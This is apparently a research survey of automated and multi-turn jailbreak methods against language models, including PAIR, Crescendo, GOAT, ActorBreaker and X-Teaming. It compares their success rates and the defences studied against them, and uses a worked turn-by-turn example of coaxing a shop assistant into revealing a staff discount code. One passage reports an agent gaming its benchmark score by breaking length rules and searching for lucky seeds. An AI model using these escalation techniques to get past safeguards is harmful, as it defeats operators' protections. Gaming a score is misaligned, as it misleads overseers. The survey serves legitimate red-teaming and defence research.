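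The agents' best method succeeded on 80% of 40 requests the agents hadn't seen, against an open OpenAI model that filters harmful requests. The best published method succeeded on 48%. Other methods, which the agents had developed on unrelated models, succeeded in all 50 prompt injections against a 70-billion-parameter Meta model trained to resist them, compared with 82% for the best of the tuned older methods. The agents mostly recombined and tuned known ideas, rarely had new ones, and did much worse without the library of published methods. These attacks still need the target's weights, so they threaten open models much more directly than closed ones.

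### Stronger attackers and stronger targets

The choice of attacker model can matter more than the details of the loop. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attackers and targets using PAIR, TAP and two other attacks, on 50 goals with up to 25 tries at each. They measured general ability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

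A model's average success as an attacker rose almost linearly with its score. For a given target, success depended on the gap between the two models, which Panfilov and colleagues define as

δ = logit(a) − logit(t),

where a and t are the attacker's and the target's scores as fractions, and logit(x) = log(x / (1 − x)). The typical curve over their targets was

logit(ASR) = 1.73 δ − 0.79.

When the attacker and target have equal scores, δ is 0 and the predicted ASR is 31%. An attacker that scores 62%, the best in the study, would succeed on about 68% of goals against a target that scores 40%, and on about 9% against one that scores 80%. Panfilov and colleagues infer that human red teamers will become less effective as models overtake them, and that every strong new open model makes existing systems easier to attack.

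The fit is good for most models, but ability is only a proxy for what protects a target. Newer models tend to have both higher scores and better safety training, and the study can't fully separate their effects. Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their scores predicted, probably because Meta had trained them very cautiously. An attacker's success correlated more strongly with its scores in subjects like psychology than in the sciences. That might mean persuasion matters, though a multiple-choice exam doesn't test it.

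Later results support the claim about attackers. Hu and colleagues tried different attacker models in their own method, which writes many messages independently instead of revising them. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate ranged from 30.5% with Vicuna-13B to 96.0% with Gemma 3 27B. On GPT-4o, an easier target, it ranged only from 82.0% to 99.5%. Replacing their instructions to the attacker with PAIR's made almost no difference.

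But the 96% result also shows that a mid-sized open model can beat a leading commercial one with enough tries, so the curve describes attacks with a certain number of tries and isn't a limit on what weaker attackers can do. General ability also seems unlikely to explain much of the hundredfold difference in jailbreak costs that FAR.AI found between leading models. The developers' safeguards are a likelier explanation.

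### Refusals, repetition and mistaken judges

Refusals by attacker models were a problem in both of the main studies. GPT-3.5 was the largest of the three attackers that Chao and colleagues tried, but it did worst, with a 69% success rate on Vicuna compared with 88% for the open model Mixtral. They attribute this to its safety training and its trouble with the required output format. Panfilov and colleagues had to train 22 open models further to stop them from refusing before using them as attackers.

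Chao and colleagues also saw results get worse beyond about 50 rounds, because the attacker got stuck generating the same thing. Even with short loops, PAIR's successes were not very varied, since the attacker found 82 of the 88 jailbreaks of Vicuna with the role-play instructions alone. PAIR is therefore less useful for finding different weaknesses than its success rate suggests.

In a loop, the judge's mistakes also change what the attacker does next. If the shop's assistant invents a code on the second try and the judge accepts it, the attacker stops before asking the third question. After a false negative, the attacker abandons a message that worked.

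Chao and colleagues compared six judges on 100 labelled replies. GPT-4 agreed with the human labels most often (88%) but counted 16% of the harmless replies as jailbreaks. They chose Llama Guard, a small open classifier that made this mistake on only 7% of harmless replies but missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. In the attack on Claude 2.1, Llama Guard flagged none of what must have been about 9,000 replies, whereas a 7% error rate on every reply would have produced a false success on almost every goal within 90 tries. It evidently rarely mistakes plain refusals for jailbreaks, and false successes are more likely to come from replies that half comply. PAIR's published rates are therefore probably not inflated much, and may well be too low because the judge misses so many real jailbreaks.

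A stronger safeguard is to score the final results with a judge that was not used in the search, as Panfilov and colleagues did. Mehrotra and colleagues used GPT-4 both in the search and for the final scoring, but they also labelled the replies by hand and got similar results.

Automated design has the same problem on a larger scale. In one *Claudini* run, the agent ran out of real improvements after about 95 versions and began to game the score, for example by using longer suffixes than the rules allowed and searching for lucky random seeds. Its score on the training task rose sharply, but its attacks did no better on tasks it hadn't seen.

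Every extra message also gives the target's owner another chance to notice the attack. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, propose to subtract something for this. A success counts as

1 − 0.2 × (K / N)²,

where K is the number of messages after the first and N is the maximum, and a failure counts as 0. The idea is sensible, but their results for PAIR don't tell us much. On all three models its score fell by exactly a fifth, for instance from 60% to 48%, which is the largest reduction the formula allows. PAIR ran through its whole budget of 20 rounds each time, so the formula charged for the budget and not for how soon the success came. The penalty of 0.2 is also arbitrary. An owner who blocks accounts after three suspicious messages would need a much larger one.

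### Feedback or extra attempts

An iterative refinement loop usually does much better than a plain request, and Promptfoo puts the gain at 60–80%. The gain may come from the attacker model rewording the request before the first try, making many tries, or using the replies to improve, though only its use of the replies makes the strategy dynamic.

Suppose p₁ is the chance that a first message succeeds, and p₂, p₃ and so on are the chances of the later ones when everything before them has failed. A loop of T rounds succeeds with probability

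1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_T),

and with T separate first messages, every factor would be 1 − p₁. Feedback helps only if revised messages do better than new first ones.

Chao and colleagues found that most of PAIR's successes came in the first or second round. Even if every round had the same chance of success, the first would produce the most successes, because loops stop once they succeed and fewer are still running in later rounds. The concentration of early successes therefore doesn't show that feedback is useless.

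*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google paper mainly about detecting misuse, tests this directly. An attacker model had ten rounds to get a harmful reply from the target without alerting a monitor. After each round, it received feedback on whether it had got past the monitor and whether the reply was harmful. The researchers ran this 20 times for each of 100 requests. They used only the first rounds to estimate how often at least one of ten independent first messages would have succeeded. For example, if 3 of the 20 first messages succeeded for a request, the estimate is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%.

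Across the 100 requests, the independent messages did better than the loop at every length from two rounds up. The estimate slightly favours the loop, because it gives independent messages no chance of success on any request where all 20 first messages failed. The researchers then improved the attacker's instructions, which raised the success rate of a single message from 20% to 26%, but the loop still did worse than independent messages. It did better only when the attacker also received three random attempts from other runs, and then by a negligible margin.

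This is one attacker design against one company's system, and a better loop might have won. But other results point the same way. With the same number of calls to the attacker model, the independent messages of Hu and colleagues succeeded on 98% of goals against GPT-4o and 92% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, far more than PAIR on both models and AutoDAN-Turbo on Claude. However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because their method also uses feedback, from models other than the target. By default, it writes 1,000 messages per goal, collects ten replies to each from two small open models, and sends the target only the 30 most successful messages. Those 10,000 replies don't count as calls to the attacker.

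Menon and Cheng also tested an attack in which a language model rewords the request once, using a persuasion technique, and the result is sent once, which makes it static by this report's definitions. It succeeded on 16%, 25% and 61% of requests on three small open models, compared with 17%, 31% and 60% for PAIR with 20 rounds. They ran each attack only once and didn't check their judge against human ratings, but a loop that makes good use of 20 replies should have done clearly better than a single attempt.

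Panfilov and colleagues found that the attacker learns very little from the judge's scores. They ran PAIR with two small attackers and judges ranging from weak to strong. Stronger judges were better at picking out the most promising message afterwards, but the share of goals on which any of the 25 messages worked hardly changed, so the attackers wrote about equally good messages whichever judge scored them. The attackers could also read the target's replies, and the experiment did not vary this.

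Some evidence also suggests that feedback helps. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (2025) describes an attack in which the attacker model receives a numerical loss for each of several messages instead of only a verdict. After this feedback, the attacker became more likely to write the kinds of messages that had a low loss, and a larger share of the attack's successes came in later rounds than with earlier methods. Hu and colleagues list its success rate as 88% on Llama-3-8B and 60% on Llama-2-7B, compared with 66% and 34% for PAIR.

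The difference may come from how much the feedback reveals. Most refusals look alike, and a refusal with a score of 0 gives the attacker little idea which change would help. A loss shows whether a failed message came close to working. TAP's scores from 1 to 10 fall in between, as do talkative replies like those of the shop's assistant, which mentioned a newsletter offer and later described its codes. If this is right, feedback should help most against talkative applications and least against a model that refuses everything in the same two sentences.

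A red team can check this on its own target without sending extra messages. If it runs the loop 20 times per goal and stores every verdict with its round number, it can use the first rounds to estimate how independent tries would do, as in Google's test.

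## Crescendo and other forms of gradual escalation

An attacker can start with a harmless request and ask for a little more after each reply, instead of rewording a single message. The best-known attack of this kind is Crescendo. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes the method and a program that automates it. All three worked at Microsoft, and the paper appeared at USENIX Security in 2025.

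### How Crescendo works

1. The attacker model, GPT-4 in the paper, reads the goal and some examples of successful attacks. It then writes a harmless opening question on a related topic.
2. The target replies. The attacker summarises the reply and writes a next question that builds on it and goes slightly further.
3. A refusal judge checks whether the target refused or a filter stepped in. If so, the program deletes the question from the target's conversation but keeps it in the attacker's notes, marked as refused. It can do this up to ten times.
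4. If there was no refusal, another judge decides whether the reply achieves the goal and estimates how close it came. The attacker receives both verdicts.
5. The run ends when the judge reports a success or after ten rounds.

Another judge reviews the reasoning of the judge in step 4. This proved necessary because GPT-4 sometimes judged that a reply did what the goal described but declined to label it a success because the content was unsafe.

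Against the online shop's assistant, with the staff discount code as the goal, a run might look like this.

| Turn | What the attacker asks for | What the assistant replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The kinds of discount that shops offer | Sale prices, newsletter offers and staff discounts |
| 2 | How the last of these works at the till | The cashier types in a code |
| 3 | The code | A refusal, so the program deletes this turn |
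| 3 again | A training note for new cashiers, based on the last answer | A note with a gap where the code goes |
| 4 | The same note with the gap filled in | A note that contains the code, so the judge ends the run |

The assistant was the first to mention staff discounts, and the attacker's later messages never mention a staff code. The last request makes sense only because the assistant's own note is still in its context.

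Backtracking matters because a conversation like this fails if any step fails. Suppose an attack takes five steps and the target goes along with each one 80% of the time. Without backtracking, the attack succeeds with probability

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%.

If the attacker can delete a refusal and try each step once more with the same chance, each step works with probability 1 − 0.2² = 96%, and the attack succeeds with probability

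0.96⁵ ≈ 82%.

When Russinovich and colleagues varied the amount of backtracking on GPT-4, the effect depended on the task. One misinformation task succeeded every time without backtracking, while a white nationalist manifesto was difficult to elicit without it. Allowing 20 rounds instead of 10 only partly made up for the lack of backtracking.

An application's tools can also end a run early. The Strands Agents version of Crescendo stops by default as soon as the target uses a tool. If the shop's assistant looked up every answer in a database, each run would end after one turn, before it could escalate. The documentation suggests turning this setting off when the tools only read information.

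### Results on the models of 2024

Russinovich and colleagues first ran Crescendo by hand, with up to four attempts per task. They succeeded in 69 of 70 combinations of task and chat system, although in two of these a filter on Google's Gemini blocked the finished reply. They then used an automated version to attack GPT-4 and Gemini Pro on 50 harmful requests, with ten runs per request.

| Attack | GPT-4: average run | GPT-4: goals achieved at least once | Gemini Pro: average run | Gemini Pro: goals achieved at least once |
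|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56.2% | 98% | 82.6% | 100% |
| PAIR | 40.0% | 76% | 33.0% | 80% |
| Many-shot (about 100 harmful examples in one prompt) | 37.0% | 86% | 35.4% | 88% |
| Contextual Interaction | 35.6% | 82% | 42.4% | 92% |
| Chain of Attack | 22.0% | 22% | 24.0% | 24% |

According to the paper's abstract, Crescendo does 29–61% better than the other attacks on GPT-4. These percentages are the gap in success rate divided by Crescendo's own rate, for example (56.2 − 40.0) / 56.2 ≈ 29% for PAIR. The gap is 16 to 34 percentage points.

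PAIR's successes are much more concentrated on easy goals than Crescendo's. If PAIR had a 40% chance of success on every goal, ten runs per goal would miss fewer than 1% of goals, but it missed 24%. Crescendo missed one goal in 50. Part of its advantage may therefore be that it reaches goals on which rewording a single message almost never works.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Russinovich and colleagues left the other attacks at their default settings, so the number of messages differs between attacks, and Chain of Attack apparently had only one run per goal. GPT-4 was the attacker, the judge and, in half of the table, the target, although the researchers checked the highest-scoring replies themselves.

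Crescendo also sometimes succeeds without escalation. In a separate test of 15 tasks on five models, the fastest run succeeded with its first message in 13 of the 75 task-model combinations. Most of these involved misinformation, which the models would evidently write with little persuasion.

All of these models are now obsolete. Russinovich and colleagues warned companies before publication, and one company worked with the researchers to improve its filters.

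### Other ways to run a conversation

Meta's GOAT chooses among known jailbreak techniques instead of escalating gradually. In *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT*, Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues (2024) gave an attacker model seven of these techniques, including hypothetical scenarios, personas and instructions to begin the reply in a certain way. At each turn, the attacker writes an observation on the last reply, a thought about its progress, a choice of technique and a message, which is the only part the target sees. In an example from Strands Agents, a GOAT attack gets an agent to reveal a planted discount code by combining a made-up diagnostic test with an instruction on how to begin the reply.

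GOAT keeps refusals in the conversation, and a judge reads the replies only after the conversation ends. With ten conversations of up to five turns per goal, the judge rated at least one reply unsafe for 97% of goals on Llama 3.1 8B and 88% on GPT-4 Turbo. The judge rates up to 50 replies per goal, and wrongly rating one of them unsafe is enough to count the attack as a success. GOAT also beat Crescendo on every model, but Pavlova and colleagues limited both to five requests per conversation, and they note that Crescendo needs more turns to reach its peak.

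Foot-in-the-Door is named after a finding in psychology. In a 1966 experiment, people who had first displayed a small sign about safe driving were much more willing to put up a large, obtrusive one later. *Foot-In-The-Door* (Weng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) had a model write twelve requests in advance, escalating from harmless to the attack's goal. After a refusal, the program deletes the request and checks the previous reply. If that reply was more cautious than its request called for, the program points this out and asks the target to revise it. Otherwise, it inserts a request halfway between the last two. *Foot In The Door* (2024) describes an earlier, different attack inspired by the same finding.

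This achieved an average of 94% of 100 goals across seven models, with three attempts per goal. The paper reports 93% for GPT-4o in its text but 88% in its table, and the average fits the table. With only the planned requests, without revisions or intermediate requests, success fell from 92% to 75% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 98% to 59% on Llama 3 8B.

*LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced ActorBreaker, also known as ActorAttack, which goes further by planning the whole conversation before contacting the target. An attacker model lists people, books, organisations and other things connected with the goal, then picks one and writes up to five questions that lead from it to the goal. In the shop example, it might start with the cashiers' handbook. The attacker model also generates the target's likely replies and uses them to word the later questions. This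 assumes that different models answer the same question similarly.

The results seem to support the theory fairly well. With three scripted conversations per goal, the prepared questions succeeded on an average of 72.7% of goals across five models. An optional step adapts the conversation to the target's replies by rewording refused questions and dropping a route if the target has no information about it. This raised the average to 81.2% but required some extra messages. Crescendo's questions are less reusable because they often refer to the original target's replies. When Russinovich and colleagues replayed them on other models, some tasks still succeeded at least 90% of the time and others almost never.

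X-Teaming divides the work among several models. Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *X-Teaming*, used four agents:

- A planner writes varied plans, each with a persona, a setting and a path from a neutral topic to the goal.
- An attacker writes the messages.
- A verifier scores each reply from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance).
- An optimiser rewrites a message, up to four times, if the score has dropped.

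If a plan runs out before the turn limit, the planner extends it. The attack succeeded on 94.3% of goals against GPT-4o and, with a larger budget, on 96.2% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Method | Are messages planned or written in response? | Does it backtrack? | What counts as success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | Written in response | Yes, after a refusal | The judge finds that any reply in the run achieves the goal |
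| GOAT | Written in response | No | The judge finds any reply in the conversation unsafe |
| Foot-in-the-Door | Twelve requests planned, repairs written in response | Yes, after a refusal | The judge finds the reply harmful and relevant to the goal |
| ActorBreaker | Planned, with optional changes in response | Rewords refused questions if the optional step is on | The judge gives a reply 5 out of 5 |
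| X-Teaming | Outline planned, messages written in response | Yes, whenever the score drops | The judge gives any reply 5 out of 5 |

The success rates of these methods are a poor basis for ranking them, because the methods are allowed very different numbers of messages. ActorBreaker's prepared version sends at most 15 messages per goal. X-Teaming's ordinary settings allow ten plans of seven turns, with up to five versions of each message, for a maximum of 350 messages. *MT-JailBench* (2026) compares five multi-turn attacks under equal limits, which is a much better basis for a ranking.

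Rahman and colleagues also tested conversations of different lengths. With ten plans and no optimiser, the success rate rose from 19.5% with two turns to 92.7% with eight, though the attacker could also send four times as many messages. Seven turns gave 70.7% under the same settings. One more turn seems unlikely to add 22 points, and the percentages fit a test of only 41 goals, so some of the difference is probably noise.

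The judge inside the attack loop can also be a weak point. *D-Judge* (2026) describes a defence that misleads the attacker's judge by rewording the target's replies without changing their meaning. X-Teaming did worse when it had to continue from turns that its judge didn't recognise as progress. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) removes this dependence on the judge by training the attacker to decide when to stop.

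### Messages that each look harmless

The simplest explanation of why escalation works is that no single message gives the target a reason to refuse. Russinovich and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 70B with a mild example, getting the model to write a paragraph containing a particular swear word. The attacker first asked for a short history of English profanity, then for a history of the word, and finally for a paragraph using "it". They estimated the chance of compliance from the probability that the reply would begin with "Sure" instead of "I", the usual start of a refusal.

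| Already answered | Next request | Chance of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | History of the word | 36.2% |
| History of profanity | History of the word | 99.99% |
| History of the word | Paragraph using "it" | 17.3% |
| Both histories | Paragraph using "it" | 99.9% |
| Both histories | Paragraph using the word, which the attacker names | Under 1% |

The last two rows differ only in whether the attacker names the word. The history was the same in both, so history alone evidently wasn't enough, and the request also had to look harmless. But the other rows show that the same request can succeed or fail depending on what came before. These results come from one conversation with one old model, and the first word of a reply only roughly indicates what the rest will be.

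Ren and colleagues found that the filter Llama Guard 2 rated ActorBreaker's messages as much less likely to be unsafe than plain requests or Crescendo's messages. Harmless wording isn't sufficient for an attack to succeed. Chain of Attack's messages looked even safer as the conversation went on, but it succeeded less often because it drifted from the goal. Harmless wording also doesn't explain some of the attacks well, since GOAT uses recognisable jailbreak techniques and the last requests in Foot-in-the-Door are openly harmful.

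*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich et al., 2025) examines what happens inside a model during Crescendo. It studies two versions of Llama 3 8B: the ordinary model and one with circuit breakers, a form of extra training that disrupts a model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful text.

They trained a classifier on this internal activity to tell harmful from harmless replies to single requests, and it was over 99% accurate on unseen examples. They then took five successful Crescendo conversations, kept the final, harmful reply fixed, and varied how much of the earlier conversation came before it. The classifier usually marked far more of the reply's tokens as harmful when only the last question preceded the reply than when one more turn was included. The share tended to fall further as they added turns.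 It rose sharply when they replaced the whole history with a direct request for the same content.

The same words therefore look more harmless inside the model after a gradual conversation than after a direct request. Bullwinkel and colleagues call their account "a possible explanation", and that caution seems right, because the classifier was trained on single exchanges and may be responding to some other difference between those and Crescendo conversations. The experiment did not include an unrelated conversation of the same length, which would have shown whether length alone has this effect. All five conversations were successful attacks, so there were no failures to compare them with.

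### The pull of earlier replies

Another explanation is that the target's own replies make further compliance more likely. After five helpful replies, a conversation is more likely to continue with help than with a refusal. In the swear-word example, Russinovich and colleagues also added the model's last reply to the history one sentence at a time. The probability of compliance generally rose with each sentence, except when the model had said the word was controversial. Removing the most influential sentence still left the final probability near 100%, so no single sentence was responsible.

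*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found something similar over longer exchanges. Models that initially refused a harmful request became much more likely to comply when a simulated user persisted. Their replies kept getting less safe even when the user's messages became safer, which is hard to explain if a model reacts only to the latest message. The paper suggests that the model's earlier concessions reinforce later ones.

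Most of the evidence suggests that it doesn't matter whether the target wrote those replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues pasted the whole Crescendo history into a single user message. The classifier's results were nearly identical, and the attack generally still worked. When they prevented the final reply from drawing on the earlier ones, the harmful share rose clearly in some conversations but barely changed in others, where the user's questions seem to have mattered more.

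Weng and colleagues provide further evidence. They took conversations from Foot-in-the-Door attacks on one model, including that model's replies, and gave them to other models. Conversations with Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 76% of goals against Mistral 7B and 70% against GPT-4o-mini, though neither target had written any of the earlier replies.

This fits poorly with the psychological explanation, in which a small act of compliance lowers the target's resistance to a larger one, because a model that is continuing someone else's replies hasn't complied with anything yet. Weng and colleagues do show that the steps matter, since keeping only the last few requests worked better than keeping the first few and jumping to the goal. But the later requests also bring much more relevant material into the conversation, so this result doesn't separate the effect of commitment from the effect of context.

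Weng and colleagues also report that the replies became more harmful as the conversation went on, from an average of 2.32 out of 5 at the first level to 4.23 at the twelfth. They read this as the model's alignment weakening. However, the requests were designed to become more harmful, so a model that simply answered each one would have given increasingly harmful replies anyway. They describe their understanding of the effect as preliminary. For now, the comparison with human commitment is best treated as a useful source of attack ideas and a conjecture about how models work.

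### Training on single messages

Most refusal training has used single requests, so a model may not have learned to recognise harm that builds up over several turns. Test results for circuit breakers, a defence against harmful outputs, seem to support this. Their inventors reported that they cut the success rate of various single-turn attacks to 3.8% on average. But when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran automated Crescendo attacks on ten goals, circuit breakers lowered the success rate only from 64.2% to 54.2%.

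Ren and colleagues tested more directly whether training on conversations helps. They used ActorBreaker to produce training conversations for Llama 3 8B and inserted a refusal where the model first gave a harmful reply. ActorBreaker's success rate was 78.0% without a defence, 28.0% with circuit breakers trained on single exchanges, and 16.5% with circuit breakers trained on the conversations. Multi-turn data helped, but training on single exchanges accounted for most of the reduction. It is unclear why single-exchange training worked so much better here than against Crescendo, though Crescendo's ten turns and ten deletions may have played a part.

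Ordinary fine-tuning on the same conversations left the success rate at 32.0%, so the training method matters as well as the data. *TRACE* (2026) pursues this idea by changing the training objective while using only single exchanges.

Rahman and colleagues built XGuard-Train, a set of 30,000 conversations, and compared it with SafeMTData, the much smaller set that Ren and colleagues had made with ActorAttack. The results for Qwen-2.5-7B show how far protection against one attack carries over to others.

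| Safety conversations added to training | X-Teaming succeeds | ActorAttack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 21.4% |
| SafeMTData, made with ActorAttack | 77.4% | 8.8% |
| XGuard-Train, made with X-Teaming | 40.9% | 18.2% |

Each training set helped mainly against the attack that had produced it. SafeMTData also lowered the model's score on school mathematics problems from 70% to 33%, while XGuard-Train lowered it to 63%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the paper gives X-Teaming's success rate after XGuard-Train as 22.6% in the text and 52.2% in the table. The table probably understates the benefit, because the 52.2% comes from a larger attack budget and the untrained model's 80.5% apparently does not.

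Other projects also report lower attack success rates. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) reduced the rate from 48.92% to 28.06% on a model that handles images and text. The training data in *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) marks both the turn that completes a jailbreak and the intermediate turns that set it up. Including the intermediate turns lowered the success of both multi-turn and single-turn attacks.

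These results show that training on conversations can make models safer, but they don't quite show that single-message training caused the problem. Rahman and colleagues' baseline had no added safety data, so any safety training might have helped. Ren and colleagues' comparison of circuit breakers is the better test, and in it the kind of data made a difference of 11.5 points on one small model.

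*ShallowDefend* (2026) identifies a different weakness: safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. This would explain why an attacker who can write the opening of the answer gets past the refusal so easily. A long, friendly conversation might have a similar effect by making the reply unlikely to open with a refusal. Nobody seems to have compared the two explanations on the same attacks. The paper's own defence has been tested only against fixed scripts, and the paper leaves adaptive attackers as an open problem.

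Much of this training has that limitation. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) notes that models trained on known attacks remain vulnerable to attackers who change their approach, so it trains an attacker and a defender together. Like other trained attackers, this one tends to settle on a narrow range of attacks, so the defender may still be unprepared for others.

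## Does the conversation itself make the difference?

Many researchers think language models are especially vulnerable in conversation. They argue that an attacker with several turns gets several chances and can adjust each message based on the last reply. The conversation history also contains the target's earlier helpful replies, which makes a refusal less likely. If so, multi-turn attacks should be inherently stronger, as Promptfoo's ranking suggests.

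These points are all true at least some of the time, but only the one about history is specific to conversation. A single-turn attacker can also send many messages, as Best-of-N does, and read the replies, as PAIR does. To show that the conversation itself matters, an experiment has to keep the number of attempts and the use of feedback equal, and vary only whether the target sees the earlier exchange.

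The answer affects what the online shop should fix. If customers get the staff discount code mainly through repeated attempts, the shop should limit how many messages they can send. If they learn from the assistant's replies, shorter and more uniform refusals would help. If the earlier messages make the assistant more likely to reveal the code, the shop needs a filter that checks whole conversations, or an assistant that drops earlier messages sooner.

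### The best attacker and the actual attacker

In one sense multi-turn attacks can't be weaker. Let A₁ be the set of all attackers that send one message, and A_T the set of those that may send up to T messages in one conversation. Every attacker in A₁ is also in A_T, because an attacker with T turns may stop after the first. So

best ASR in A_T ≥ best ASR in A₁.

This follows from how the sets are defined, not from how language models behave. It would hold even if a long history made the target more careful, because the best attacker would then stop early. It also can't be used to judge a particular method, such as Crescendo, which opens with a harmless question even when a disguised request would have worked immediately.

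The inequality also assumes one conversation on each side. With a budget of five messages, an attacker could hold one five-turn conversation or start five separate ones, and neither option includes the other. Five conversations give the attacker five clean starts, while a refusal in a single conversation may stay in the history. According to *Not All Turns Matter*, attacks on the small model Qwen2.5-7B could recover from a refusal in the first two turns, but attacks on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b rarely did. Only an attacker that can start a new conversation at any point is sure to do at least as well as an attacker limited to either option.

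Particular multi-turn methods often do worse than single-message attacks. *SEMA-Auto* tested several multi-turn attacks alongside FlipAttack, a static attack that reverses the characters of the request. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, FlipAttack succeeded on 47.8% of HarmBench goals, compared with 37.7% for X-Teaming and 30.8% for Crescendo. On the older and smaller Llama 3.1 8B, however, FlipAttack succeeded on 1.3% and Crescendo on 48.4%, perhaps because the small model can't read reversed text.

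The single-turn attack AutoDAN-Turbo shows the opposite pattern in *Not All Turns Matter*. Averaged over three sets of requests, it succeeded 71% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B, against 37% for ActorBreaker. On gpt-oss-20b, which resists single messages much better, it succeeded 4% of the time, against 35% for ActorBreaker. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* also found 2024 models that were clearly weaker against one format or the other, but neither format was consistently more effective, and it ran each prompt only once.

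A multi-turn attacker also has to stop at the right time. *SEMA-Auto* normally judges only the last reply of a conversation, and by that measure GOAT succeeded on an average of 17.6% of goals across five models. The average was 63.0% when a success at any turn counted. Some of the difference must arise because the judge has more replies to misjudge. But GOAT also gets no verdict until the end, so it can reach its goal and then carry on into a refusal or another subject.

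### From one turn to five

*AutoAdv* (Reddy, Zagula and Saban, 2025) reported one of the larger gains from adding turns. Its attacker model, Grok-3-mini, rewrites a harmful request and sends it. If the judge rates the attempt a failure, the attacker uses the reply to write a follow-up in the same conversation. On Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate was 35% with one turn and 86% with up to five.

They credit the adaptive exchange, and suggest that long conversations erode the target's defences. However, the attacker with five turns also had up to five attempts. If one attempt succeeds 35% of the time, five independent attempts would succeed with probability

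1 − 0.65⁵ ≈ 88%.

That is slightly more than the conversations achieved. The real figure would be lower because some goals are harder than others, but the result is compatible with feedback and history adding little or nothing. Testing five fresh rewrites of each request by the same attacker model would have shown how much of the 51-point gain came from trying again.

A later paper with the same title, *AutoAdv* (2025), found that attack success rose over six turns on all four target models, with much smaller gains at the later turns. It presents this as evidence that prolonged conversation weakens safeguards. Repeated attempts alone would produce a curve of the same shape, because attacks with easy goals succeed first.

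### Scripted conversations on matched goals

Scripted conversations allow a comparison of multi-turn and single-turn attacks without the effect of feedback. In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 10,389 such conversations, each two to six turns long, covering 2,665 distinct goals. They then had the model ADV-LLM write single-turn attacks for the same goals. The conversations succeeded more often, and their lead grew with the number of turns.

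Matching the goals makes this comparison better than most, but the two sides still differed in ways that favoured the conversations. A different attacker wrote the single messages. More seriously, Song and colleagues built the collection by testing candidate conversations on several open models and keeping those that succeeded in at least 75% of the tests. The single messages apparently did not have to pass such a test. The conversations of different lengths also had different goals, which may partly explain the growing lead.

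They also report that six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8 points in the five categories of harm where single messages had succeeded least often. Choosing the categories that way exaggerates the gain, because some will have had low single-turn results by chance.

A smaller test in the appendix is more informative. Song and colleagues had their trained attackers write conversations for 50 new goals from another set of red-team requests, and apparently did not keep only the successful conversations.

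| Target | Original request, one message | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

The gains from two to six turns range from about 3 to 13 points, much smaller than those in the main comparison. More than six turns helped slightly on two models and hurt on the third. The longer conversations also drifted further from the original goal, which may explain why they didn't help more.

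Even these gains may come partly from better wording rather than from conversation. The single message was the request as it stood in the other set, while an attacker trained on successful jailbreaks wrote the conversations. With 50 goals, 8% is also only four successes.

### The same messages all at once

Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, compressed each of 537 successful jailbreak conversations that professional red teamers had written by hand into a single message. A simple program left out the model's replies, listed the user's messages in order as bullet points, numbered items or entries in Python code, and added an instruction to answer them in turn. For the shop's assistant, the list might contain questions about discounts in general, then about how staff discounts work at the till, and finally about a training note for cashiers.

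The table shows the share of attacks that scored at least 0.25 on StrongREJECT's scale. All four targets are from 2024, so the absolute rates are out of date.

| Target | Original conversation | Bullet points | Numbered | Python | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 81.4% | 68.2% | 85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2% | 87.3% | 88.6% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 63.1% | 62.6% | 59.2% | 70.6% |
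| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 88.8% | 87.5% | 86.8% | 95.9% |

Ha and colleagues emphasise the last column, where the single messages do better on every model, by up to 17.5 points. But in that column the compressed attack gets three tries and the conversation only one. When each format is compared separately, the single messages did better in six of the twelve comparisons and worse in the other six, with an average gain of less than 2 points. It is still striking that compressing a conversation into a single message seems to make the attack almost no less effective.

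When only a perfect score of 1.0 counted, however, the compressed version did worse in ten of the twelve comparisons. On GPT-4o mini, for example, the conversations got a perfect score 31.7% of the time and the compressed versions between 15.6% and 22.9%. A target that has to answer several questions in one reply may give each less detail. The judge read the whole reply to a compressed attack but only the last reply of a conversation, so the compressed attacks had more text in which to earn a score.

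The test doesn't remove the build-up, either. The target answers the listed questions in order within a single turn, so when it reaches the last one, its earlier answers are already part of the text it is continuing. Similarly, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that Crescendo generally still worked when they pasted the whole exchange into one message. Both results suggest that the division into turns matters little, but they don't show how much the earlier material matters.

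Dividing an attack into turns did help against a filter. Llama Guard 3 let through 66.1% of the original conversations, compared with 56.6% to 58.5% of the single messages, depending on their format. Some tactics also depend on the target's earlier replies. For instance, an instruction to continue from a refusal makes little sense before the target has refused anything.

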